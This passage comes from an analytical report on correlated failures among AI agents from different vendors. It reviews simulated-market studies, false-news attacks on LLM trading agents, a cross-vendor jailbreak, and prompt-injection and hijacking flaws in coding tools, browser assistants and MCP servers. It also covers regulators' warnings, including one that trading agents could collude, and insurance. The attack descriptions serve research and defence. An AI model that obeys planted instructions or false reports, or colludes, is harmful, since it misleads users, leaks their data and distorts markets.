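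The remainders were correlated across models, so averaging could not eliminate them. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models were averaged, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.48.

Ross and colleagues then compared all 21 pairs of models. The remainders of more capable models were more strongly correlated, whether capability was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by people's ratings of chat answers. Sharing a provider made no significant difference to the correlation. The researchers conclude that buying models from more providers would not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

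The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model shifts six data points. The reported *p*-values of about 0.001 or less therefore overstate the certainty. A fairer test would shuffle the capability scores among the seven models many times and count how often the shuffled scores predicted the correlations as well as the real scores did.

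The evidence about providers is even weaker. An appendix lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If the seven in the experiment came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider. No pair consisted of two copies of one model, so the experiment did not test the case of rival firms building on the same base model.

A high correlation can also arise without shared mistakes. The fitted line accounts only for the price gap, so a sensible reaction to the price trend or an analyst's opinion ends up in the remainder. More capable models may react to such things more consistently. Suppose half the variance of each model's remainder comes from a common reaction and half from independent noise, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Halving the noise variance raises the correlation to 0.5/0.75 = 0.67, although the common reaction hasn't changed.

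### A simulated market with and without false commentary

In their second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated trading in a single stock over 100 rounds. The stock's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest placed random orders. The AI traders saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and shares, and an imprecise estimate of the true value. After each round the price moved in proportion to purchases minus sales.

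With all three models, the price stayed closer to the true value when there were more AI traders, in five runs of each set-up. However, the AI traders, unlike the random traders, had an estimate of the true value. A simple program that bought below the estimate and sold above it should also have kept the price closer to the true value, but Ross and colleagues didn't include one for comparison.

They then added eight market comments to what every AI trader read in every round. In one version, the comments were neutral or pointed in different directions. In the other, all eight falsely claimed that the estimate of true value was 25% to 30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. That instruction makes the false comments partly a prompt injection.

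With neutral commentary, every order the AI traders placed pushed the price towards the true value. The table shows the results with the false commentary and with no commentary. All figures are for markets with only AI traders.

| Model | Size of order per unit of price gap, no commentary | Average pricing error, no commentary | Orders in the right direction, false commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Flash Lite without commentary) | 1.51 | 1.33 | 68% |
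| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 42% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, did worst and pushed the price the wrong way more than half the time. Three models are too few to show that capability was the reason. Sonnet may also have been better at following the instruction in the comments.

The pricing error rose with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline. Ross and colleagues say this baseline is the market with only random traders, but that is hard to reconcile with the size of the errors. Random orders leave the price at its starting point on average. If the price started at 100, the average error in that market was at least about 10, and five to seven times that is 50 or more. Traders who fully believed the commentary would settle on a price 25% to 30% too low, an error of only 26 to 31. Either the price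 fell far below the value the commentary implied, or the multiple refers to a different baseline, such as the market with neutral commentary.

The experiment shows that AI traders can go from improving prices to distorting them when they all read the same false text. But it had only three runs of each set-up, and real traders rarely read eight unanimous comments with nothing to contradict them.

### Shared text or shared model?

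Every AI trader in a given market ran on the same model and read the same false comments, so the experiment can't show whether the shared model or the shared comments made the traders err together. Separating the two effects would require four kinds of market, combining either one model or several with either identical or varied comments.

An appendix on mixed populations offers algebra instead of a test. It divides the remainder of each trader's order into a part common to all traders, a part common to those with the same model family, and an individual part. Let *p*, *a* and *e* be their shares of the variance, adding up to 1. Two traders in the same family then have a correlation of *p* + *a*, and two in different families have a correlation of *p*. If a large population is divided equally among *K* families, 1/*K* of the pairs share a family, and the average is:

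average correlation = *p* + *a*/*K*

With *p* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.3, for instance, the correlation is 0.5 with one family, 0.35 with two and 0.275 with four, and it never falls below 0.2 however many families there are.

Ross and colleagues treat the false commentary as entirely part of *p*, and so conclude that mixing models would give no protection against it. But in their own results, the share of orders in the right direction ranged from 42% to 68% when different models read the same kind of commentary. The reaction evidently depends partly on the model, so mixing models may give some protection. Their algebra also assumes that the family parts are unrelated across families, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that capable models from different companies behave alike.

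The simulated traders also behaved alike for a reason unrelated to their models. They all started with the same portfolio, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. Real firms hold different portfolios, which should spread their orders out more.

### Choosing alike when it pays to differ

Traders often do better by not following the crowd, for example by buying while others are forced to sell. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether language models can deliberately make different choices. They asked 16 models and 301 Americans 12 open questions, such as requests to name a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. One group only had to give a valid answer, one had to match an unseen partner's answer, and one had to give a different answer from the partner's. Each model answered each question 50 times under each of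 these conditions.

The table shows how often two independent respondents gave the same answer.

| Pair | No reason to agree | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

All three kinds of pair responded to the rewards, but copies of one model still collided about seven times as often as people when they were supposed to differ. Pairing different models instead cut collisions from 27% to 9%. Pairs of models that agreed without a reward also tended to agree when they should have differed, so a simple test of how similar models are may help predict which agents will make the same choice.

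Choosing at random would avoid most collisions, since two people who pick letters at random match only 1/26 = 3.8% of the time. The models' responses often included a plan to choose something obscure, but two copies can easily settle on the same obscure answer. Agreement fell when Ballestero and colleagues prompted the models to list many valid answers and then pick one at random. Agreement also varied widely between models. Copies of Google's Gemma3-27B gave the same answer 93% of the time even when instructed to differ, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 did so only 11% of the time.

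Naming a colour is very different from trading, and nobody was trying to mislead the models. The copies also received identical questions, whereas two firms' agents have different instructions and portfolios. Giving the models different personal characteristics, based on those of the human participants, reduced agreement. Three kitchen shops that wanted to avoid bidding for the same scarce saucepans might therefore get some of the benefit of separate models by giving their agents different information.

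Evidence from real markets is scarce. Ballestero and colleagues cite a field study in which Cao and colleagues (2026) found monoculture emerging in cryptocurrency markets as traders gained access to generative AI.

### One false news item and several trading agents

Wang and Saxena come closer to testing an exploit that works on many traders. Their attacker can only publish posts that a trading agent's news feed picks up. The agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, reads news and market data for a share and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. An attack succeeds if a false post changes the agent's action or order size.

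Across 15 American shares, false market information succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 14% for text that tried to override the agent's instructions. Two false reports about company executives worked every time on all 15. The agent was following its instructions, which told it to act on news. However, the result depended heavily on presentation. In a small test on one share, removing cues that made a report look credible cut its success rate from 100% to zero, though the claim stayed the same.

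Wang and Saxena tested other companies' models on three shares, using the 12 items that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini. They presented each item in two ways, flagged as adversarial or mixed in with the real headlines.

| Model | Flagged | Mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0% | 46% |

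The mixed-in items changed the decisions of all four models, so a false report can threaten agents from several companies. A tester who had used only flagged items would have concluded that Claude was immune.

The averages don't show how often one item misled all four models at once. The share could be between zero and 46%, and it would be about 14% if the models' failures were unrelated. The effect on the price also depends on the direction of the trades, because opposite trades cancel out. In another test on GPT-4o-mini, 87% of the changed decisions were the ones the false item was meant to cause, so most of the induced trades would push the price the same way.

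A further comparison used three OpenAI models, five of the strongest items and five shares, with the items flagged.

| Type of false information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a specific event | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| General claim about market mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Made-up market indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Same claim from several supposed sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |

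GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about equally vulnerable overall (44% and 45%), but to different kinds of false information. GPT-4o ignored the made-up indicators that often misled GPT-5, while GPT-5 was much better at resisting false reports of events. An attacker who wanted to mislead both would have to choose the false information carefully. Most of these rates come from only 15 runs, and none of the models is among the strongest available in late 2026. Wang and Saxena argue that small, cheap models are the realistic choice for ordinary investors, because news loses its trading value while slower models are still reasoning.

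Even agents with the same model can react differently. Made-up indicators changed 91% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions when it would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it would otherwise have bought. In a smaller test, none of the items changed its decision on shares it already owned, because it was going to sell them anyway. A cautious trading setting cut the average success rate from 70% to 28%.

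The arrangement of the agents also mattered. In a test on eight shares, attacks on a single agent succeeded 75% of the time. The rate was 9% when three analyst agents reported to another agent, which summarised their views for the trader. When the three analysts debated with one another instead, the rate was 74%, apparently because the debate led them to agree on the false report.

Wang and Saxena also cite two studies by other researchers. In one, Rizvani and colleagues altered one day's headlines in ways that people wouldn't notice and fed them to nine models that judge market mood. This cut annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points in the trading system they studied. In the other, language models that set prices changed their decisions when the researchers altered the number format, the order of competitors or the commentary, even though the underlying values didn't change. The kitchen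 shops' agents could have the same problem.

None of this measures the effect on a market. Wang and Saxena use several models and assume that thousands of agents read the same feed and follow nearly identical policies, but they test agents one at a time on historical prices that the agents' orders can't move. In their simulations, a false item made an agent with $20,000 to spend trade about $16,000 of shares. A thousand such agents would trade $16 million, which could move a small company's share price but hardly Apple's. Ross and colleagues do simulate the price, but with only one model at a time. Putting one false item into a simulated market with several models would combine the two approaches.

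### How much trading AI agents do

The authorities have better evidence for their statements about current use than for their warnings about herding. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* says there was "little evidence" that firms used advanced AI in core trading and investment. The committee, which watches for risks to the whole British financial system, said this was because firms judged that the unpredictability of these systems outweighed the likely gains. It expected the risk to grow as firms expanded their use of AI.

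Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a similar account in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026). She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. In November the committee still thought that agents had limited use in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

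The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, provides some numbers. Business Quarter reports the share of respondents that used each kind of agent:

- agents that support decisions under human control: 80%
- agents that act within defined restrictions: 46%
- agents with conditional autonomy: 22%
- agents with broad autonomy: 2%

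These figures cover financial firms' use of agents in general, so the share that lets agents trade may be much smaller. They also leave out private investors. Wang and Saxena report that the brokers Robinhood, Interactive Brokers and Public.com now let customers connect AI agents that trade for them. Some financial institutions have instead restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter.

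Neither the survey figures nor the Bank's statements show how many trading agents share a model. Wang and Saxena point out that developers keep profitable agents secret, so outsiders would struggle to count them.

### Warnings about agents that react alike

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* of April 2025 sets out its committee's concerns about AI, including its use in banks' and insurers' core decisions and in financial markets, reliance on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. In March 2026, the committee added that a firm may gain from deploying agents while making markets more prone to sharp movements for everyone. The hiring firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model similarly ignore the harm to their rivals.

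Breeden warned in June 2026 that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could make prices swing more in a crisis. On 12 November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

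The committee widened the warning on 26 November. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups, and that AI is making the financial system more interconnected through common technologies and suppliers. Business Quarter's account also describes the danger that agents could move deposits and investments so fast that banks and regulators have little time to respond, even if every agent works as intended.

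These warnings are reasoned judgments about what could happen, and the Bank doesn't cite a case in which language-model agents have caused a market to fall. The Bank still treats the question as open. Breeden (2026) told Parliament in a letter on 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that the Bank was working on simulations to learn when trading agents would herd.

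That work became public in June, when the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. According to a BIS poster, the aims include finding out what makes agents behave alike and comparing them with traders that follow simple rules, a comparison Ross and colleagues did not make.

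Researchers at the European Central Bank (ECB) have simulated a related danger, a rush by investors to withdraw money from a fund. They compared language models with programs that learn by trial and error. The ECB concludes that financial stability may depend as much on the type of AI as on the state of the economy. If so, findings about older trading algorithms, including the ones involved in the Flash Crash, may not apply to agents built on language models.

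### Proposed remedies

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the G20 countries, published reports on AI in November 2024 and October 2025. According to Business Quarter, it has since drawn up 12 practices for financial firms, covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incidents. These practices can make each firm safer, but a firm that tests only its own agent can't discover that its rivals' agents would make the same trade. Ross and colleagues therefore want regulators to measure the correlation between models across the whole market.

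British law also lets the Treasury designate important suppliers as critical third parties, which brings them under the financial regulators' oversight. By April 2026 it hadn't designated any, though preparations were advancing, according to Breeden's letter. The main purpose of designation is to limit the harm if a supplier's service fails or is disrupted, which is a different problem from a model that runs normally but treats a false report as true.

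Breeden's speech raised two remedies for markets. The first is to build public goals, such as stability, into the agents' objectives. The second is to set limits like the circuit breakers that halt trading after a sharp fall, or a switch that stops faulty agents across the market. A halt can work whether the agents share a model, a news feed or only a harmful pattern of behaviour. But it comes after prices have started to move, and a false report may have misled many agents by then.

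Firms could act earlier by limiting how much an agent may trade on unconfirmed news, which Wang and Saxena suggest but haven't tested. In their simulations, an agent typically traded $16,000 on a false item. If every firm capped such trades at $2,000, an eighth as much, the formula for overpayment implies that the agents' combined loss from moving the price would fall to 1/64 of what it was. The cap would also make agents slower to profit from news that turned out to be true.

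## Security flaws found in several vendors' agents at once

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, wrote that all four had the same underlying flaw. That flaw was a general pattern in which companies had given a model access to people's mail, calendars or memory and let it act for them. The teams broke the agents in four different ways, so their work isn't evidence that one exploit can work against several firms' agents.

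Manifold Security's attack, for example, affected Claude for Chrome, the extension that lets Anthropic's model operate a browser. The product never checked whether a user's click was real, so another extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking. A rival assistant that checked that clicks were real would have been safe from this attack even if it used the same Claude model.

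Other disclosures do describe one flaw or technique that affected several companies.

### A jailbreak for nearly all the leading models

In April 2025 the security company HiddenLayer announced a technique that got past the safety guardrails of nearly all the leading models. *Universal Bypass Discovery* (Sestito, 2025) lists models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. HiddenLayer calls the technique a prompt injection, but it is closer to a jailbreak.

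Except for Microsoft, whose Copilot runs on OpenAI's models, these companies train their own models, so shared weights can't explain why the technique worked on so many. But because an attacker can adapt a technique to each model, its success across models is weaker evidence of transfer than the Gray Swan reruns of fixed texts. A list of affected models also doesn't show whether a model fails every time or once in fifty tries.

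VentureBeat describes another Gray Swan challenge, with Britain's AI Security Institute, in which 1.8 million attacks broke all 22 models. Different attacks may have broken different models, so this result doesn't show that the models shared a weakness.

### Coding tools with similar features

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI coding tools, found over six months. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline, according to The Hacker News (2025).

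The attacks used planted instructions to make the model leak data or run the attacker's code through a legitimate feature of the coding program. A feature that is safe when only programmers use it can become dangerous when an agent can use it too.

Marzouk was most surprised that several of these attack sequences affected every tool tested. This is better evidence of a shared weakness than a list of unrelated bugs. However, many coding tools offer the same few models, so the tools tested may have shared a model as well as similar features. Running one sequence in each tool with several different models can separate the effects of the model from those of the features.

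Twenty-four of the vulnerabilities received a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue of security flaws. Customers can use the identifier to check whether they have an affected product, but it isn't evidence that criminals have exploited the flaw or that the vendor has fixed it.

### Five browser assistants and one extension

In September 2026, the security company Forever Security showed that one browser extension could take over the AI features of five products (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*, 2026). This is a clearer case of shared design, since all five are based on Chromium, Google's open-source browser code.

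Each product has a browser component that can act for the user and a model on the company's servers that sends it commands. The component accepts commands only from one trusted web page. Forever Security's extension, which needed only two common permissions, took control of that page and sent commands as if they came from the company. The attacker therefore didn't have to manipulate the model with planted text.

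The damage depended on what each company had allowed its assistant to do.

| Product | What the extension could do | Reward paid to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Read files, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone | $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Read files, take screenshots, see browsing history, control the agent | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Control the agent | $5,000 |
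| Opera Neon | Control the agent | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | $600 |

The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no CVE and rest on Forever Security's account, though the rewards suggest that the companies accepted them. All five attacks were demonstrations, and each worked only if the user had installed the attacker's extension.

AI browsers can also share a weakness to misleading text. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX got several of them, including Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, to bypass their guardrails. But such attacks don't always work on every browser. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes tests in which researchers tricked the agents in four of seven browsers into handing over personal data. The results for the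 three that resisted are just as informative, but few disclosures include such results.

Criminals can exploit a shared browser without misleading any agent. In December 2025, Koi Security described a malicious Chrome extension with more than 6 million users. It collected every prompt and answer from ten AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, according to Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025). The number of victims may be lower, since some people who installed the extension may never have used a chatbot.

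### Agents that trust their colleagues

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) describes repairs at five organisations: Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital department and an Indonesian city. The report relies on Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher who demonstrated the flaw. All five used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents communicate with tools and with one another.

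The French site Developpez.com explains in *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* that MCP servers store agents' login details, and that agents by default trust any other agent inside the organisation. An attacker who plants an instruction with the right agent can therefore make a server send requests, possibly to systems that the attacker can't reach directly. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery.

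Le Fil IA's *MCP pour la communication entre agents* (2026), an AI-written news summary, adds that the attack targets a particular agent, such as one that translates text, rather than the language model. That agent's safeguards may be loose enough to let the attacker's instruction through, and the next agent obeys because it trusts the sender. At a kitchen shop, a translation agent could read a foreign supplier's listing and pass a hidden instruction to the ordering agent. The same attack could work on a rival shop that uses a different model but connects its agents in the same way.

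Mohiuddin also tested agents at the security company Rapid7 and in the US federal government, according to Le Fil IA, but neither is among the five organisations that Stanciuc names. Results for every organisation tested would give a better idea of how common the flaw is than a list of those that fixed it.

### Shared design or shared weights?

If competing agents failed together because they shared a model, switching one of them to a different model should often have protected it. The table applies this test to the five main cases.

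| Flaw | What the products shared | Would another model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak technique | Similar responses to one kind of prompt | Rarely, since nearly all leading models failed |
| Coding tools | Features that an agent could misuse | Perhaps, if it had ignored the planted instructions |
| Extension that collected chats | The browser | No |
| Extension that took over assistants | Chromium and a similar product design | Probably not, since the orders seemed to come from the company |
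| MCP servers | A protocol and trust between agents | Perhaps, if it had refused the instruction |

None of the five cases clearly depended on shared weights. Browsers, protocols and product features explain most of the known cases, and the jailbreak technique worked on models that companies had trained separately. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) describes another attack that fits this pattern. The attack, published in July 2026, turned both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents against users who had deployed them for cyber defence.

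VentureBeat's figures also show that one model can be much easier to attack in one kind of product than in another. When Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 on coding, attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded 63.0% of the time within 100 attempts. When the model was operating a computer with extra reasoning, they never succeeded, even with 200 attempts. The tasks and attacks also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of product design.

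But disclosures are a poor way to count failures caused by shared weights. Researchers who find a weakness in GPT-5 usually report it as a flaw in GPT-5, so it appears to affect one vendor even if hundreds of companies have built products on that model. The coding-tool disclosures have the opposite problem, because they name many vendors whose products may have been running the same model. A fair count would record which model each affected product was using.

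Researchers also tend to publish attacks that work. If a team tries 100 exploits from one product on a rival product and publishes only the ten that succeed, readers won't see the 90 failures. Case reports can therefore prove that one flaw can affect several companies' agents, but they can't establish how often this happens.

### How quickly companies made repairs

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in early January 2026, and Forever Security's Gal Weizman described it publicly in March. Microsoft fixed the related flaw in Edge on 2 July. If Edge was vulnerable throughout, its users remained exposed for at least three months after the basic idea became public. Microsoft's response time can't be worked out from these dates, because it depends on when Weizman reported the Edge flaw. Both browsers use Chromium, but Google's fix evidently didn't protect Edge.

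The MCP repairs were also separate. Google and the four other organisations acknowledged their vulnerabilities over about five months, according to Le Fil IA. Safer protocol defaults might help new users, but organisations already running vulnerable servers would still have to change those servers.

In theory, the developer of a hosted model can protect all its customers at once by patching the model. The closest example is GPT-5. VentureBeat reports that outside testers' attacks on it succeeded 89% of the time at first and less than 1% within two weeks of patching. It doesn't report whether every product built on GPT-5 received the change at the same time, and a customer that stayed on an older version might not have received it at all.

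The drop may also overstate how much safer GPT-5 became. VentureBeat describes an October 2025 paper, by researchers from several institutions including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences were originally published with attack success rates near zero. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

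Repairs that customers must install themselves can help attackers. Mike Riemer, an executive at the software company Ivanti, told VentureBeat that attackers can now work out within 72 hours what a patch repairs. Customers who take longer to install it are exposed to those attackers. Companies that run their own copies of an open-weight model could face similar time pressure, but there seems to be no public record of how quickly they have replaced a model after someone found a flaw in it. DoorDash's figure of six months for one embedded model is only a forecast.

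### What insurers are willing to cover

By late November 2025, three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, were asking US regulators to let them limit their exposure to AI claims, according to TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* attributes the requests partly to fear of correlated losses, in which one failure leads to many claims. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG told Illinois regulators it expected claims related to generative AI to increase.

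The insurer WR Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI, even if a company only sells a product that contains AI. Chubb, another insurer, covers some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents, in which a single model failure affects many clients at once, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

An exclusion like Chubb's gives a company a reason to care whether its rivals use the same model. Suppose a kitchen shop could lose €100,000 to an exploit and can buy insurance at a price equal to the average claim:

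| | Popular model | Rare model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss in a year | 5% | 6% |
| Part of that chance due to widespread failures | 4% | 0.6% |
| Cost of insurance for other failures | €1,000 | €5,400 |
| Average uninsured loss | €4,000 | €600 |

The popular model costs an average of €5,000 a year, compared with €6,000 for the rare model. But without insurance, the popular model leaves the shop with a 4% chance of losing €100,000, compared with 0.6% for the rare one. A shop that couldn't survive such a loss might pay the extra €1,000 for the rare model. If it had full insurance at the same kind of price, it would have no reason to pay more.

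Insurers and clients could easily disagree about which incidents count. In the browser case, the same idea worked on five companies' products, but the consequences differed and at least two companies made separate repairs. The models also hadn't failed in the usual sense, because the orders seemed to come from the company itself. If a policy excludes only failures of a single model, the insurer might still have to pay many claims at once for a flaw in a browser or protocol.

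The Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine, Actuarial Review, also warns of systemic risks from widely used AI tools, including for the many organisations whose websites depend on externally hosted models. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should promote better risk management instead of excluding AI from coverage. Insurers could start by asking clients which models, protocols and browsers their agents use, and which versions.
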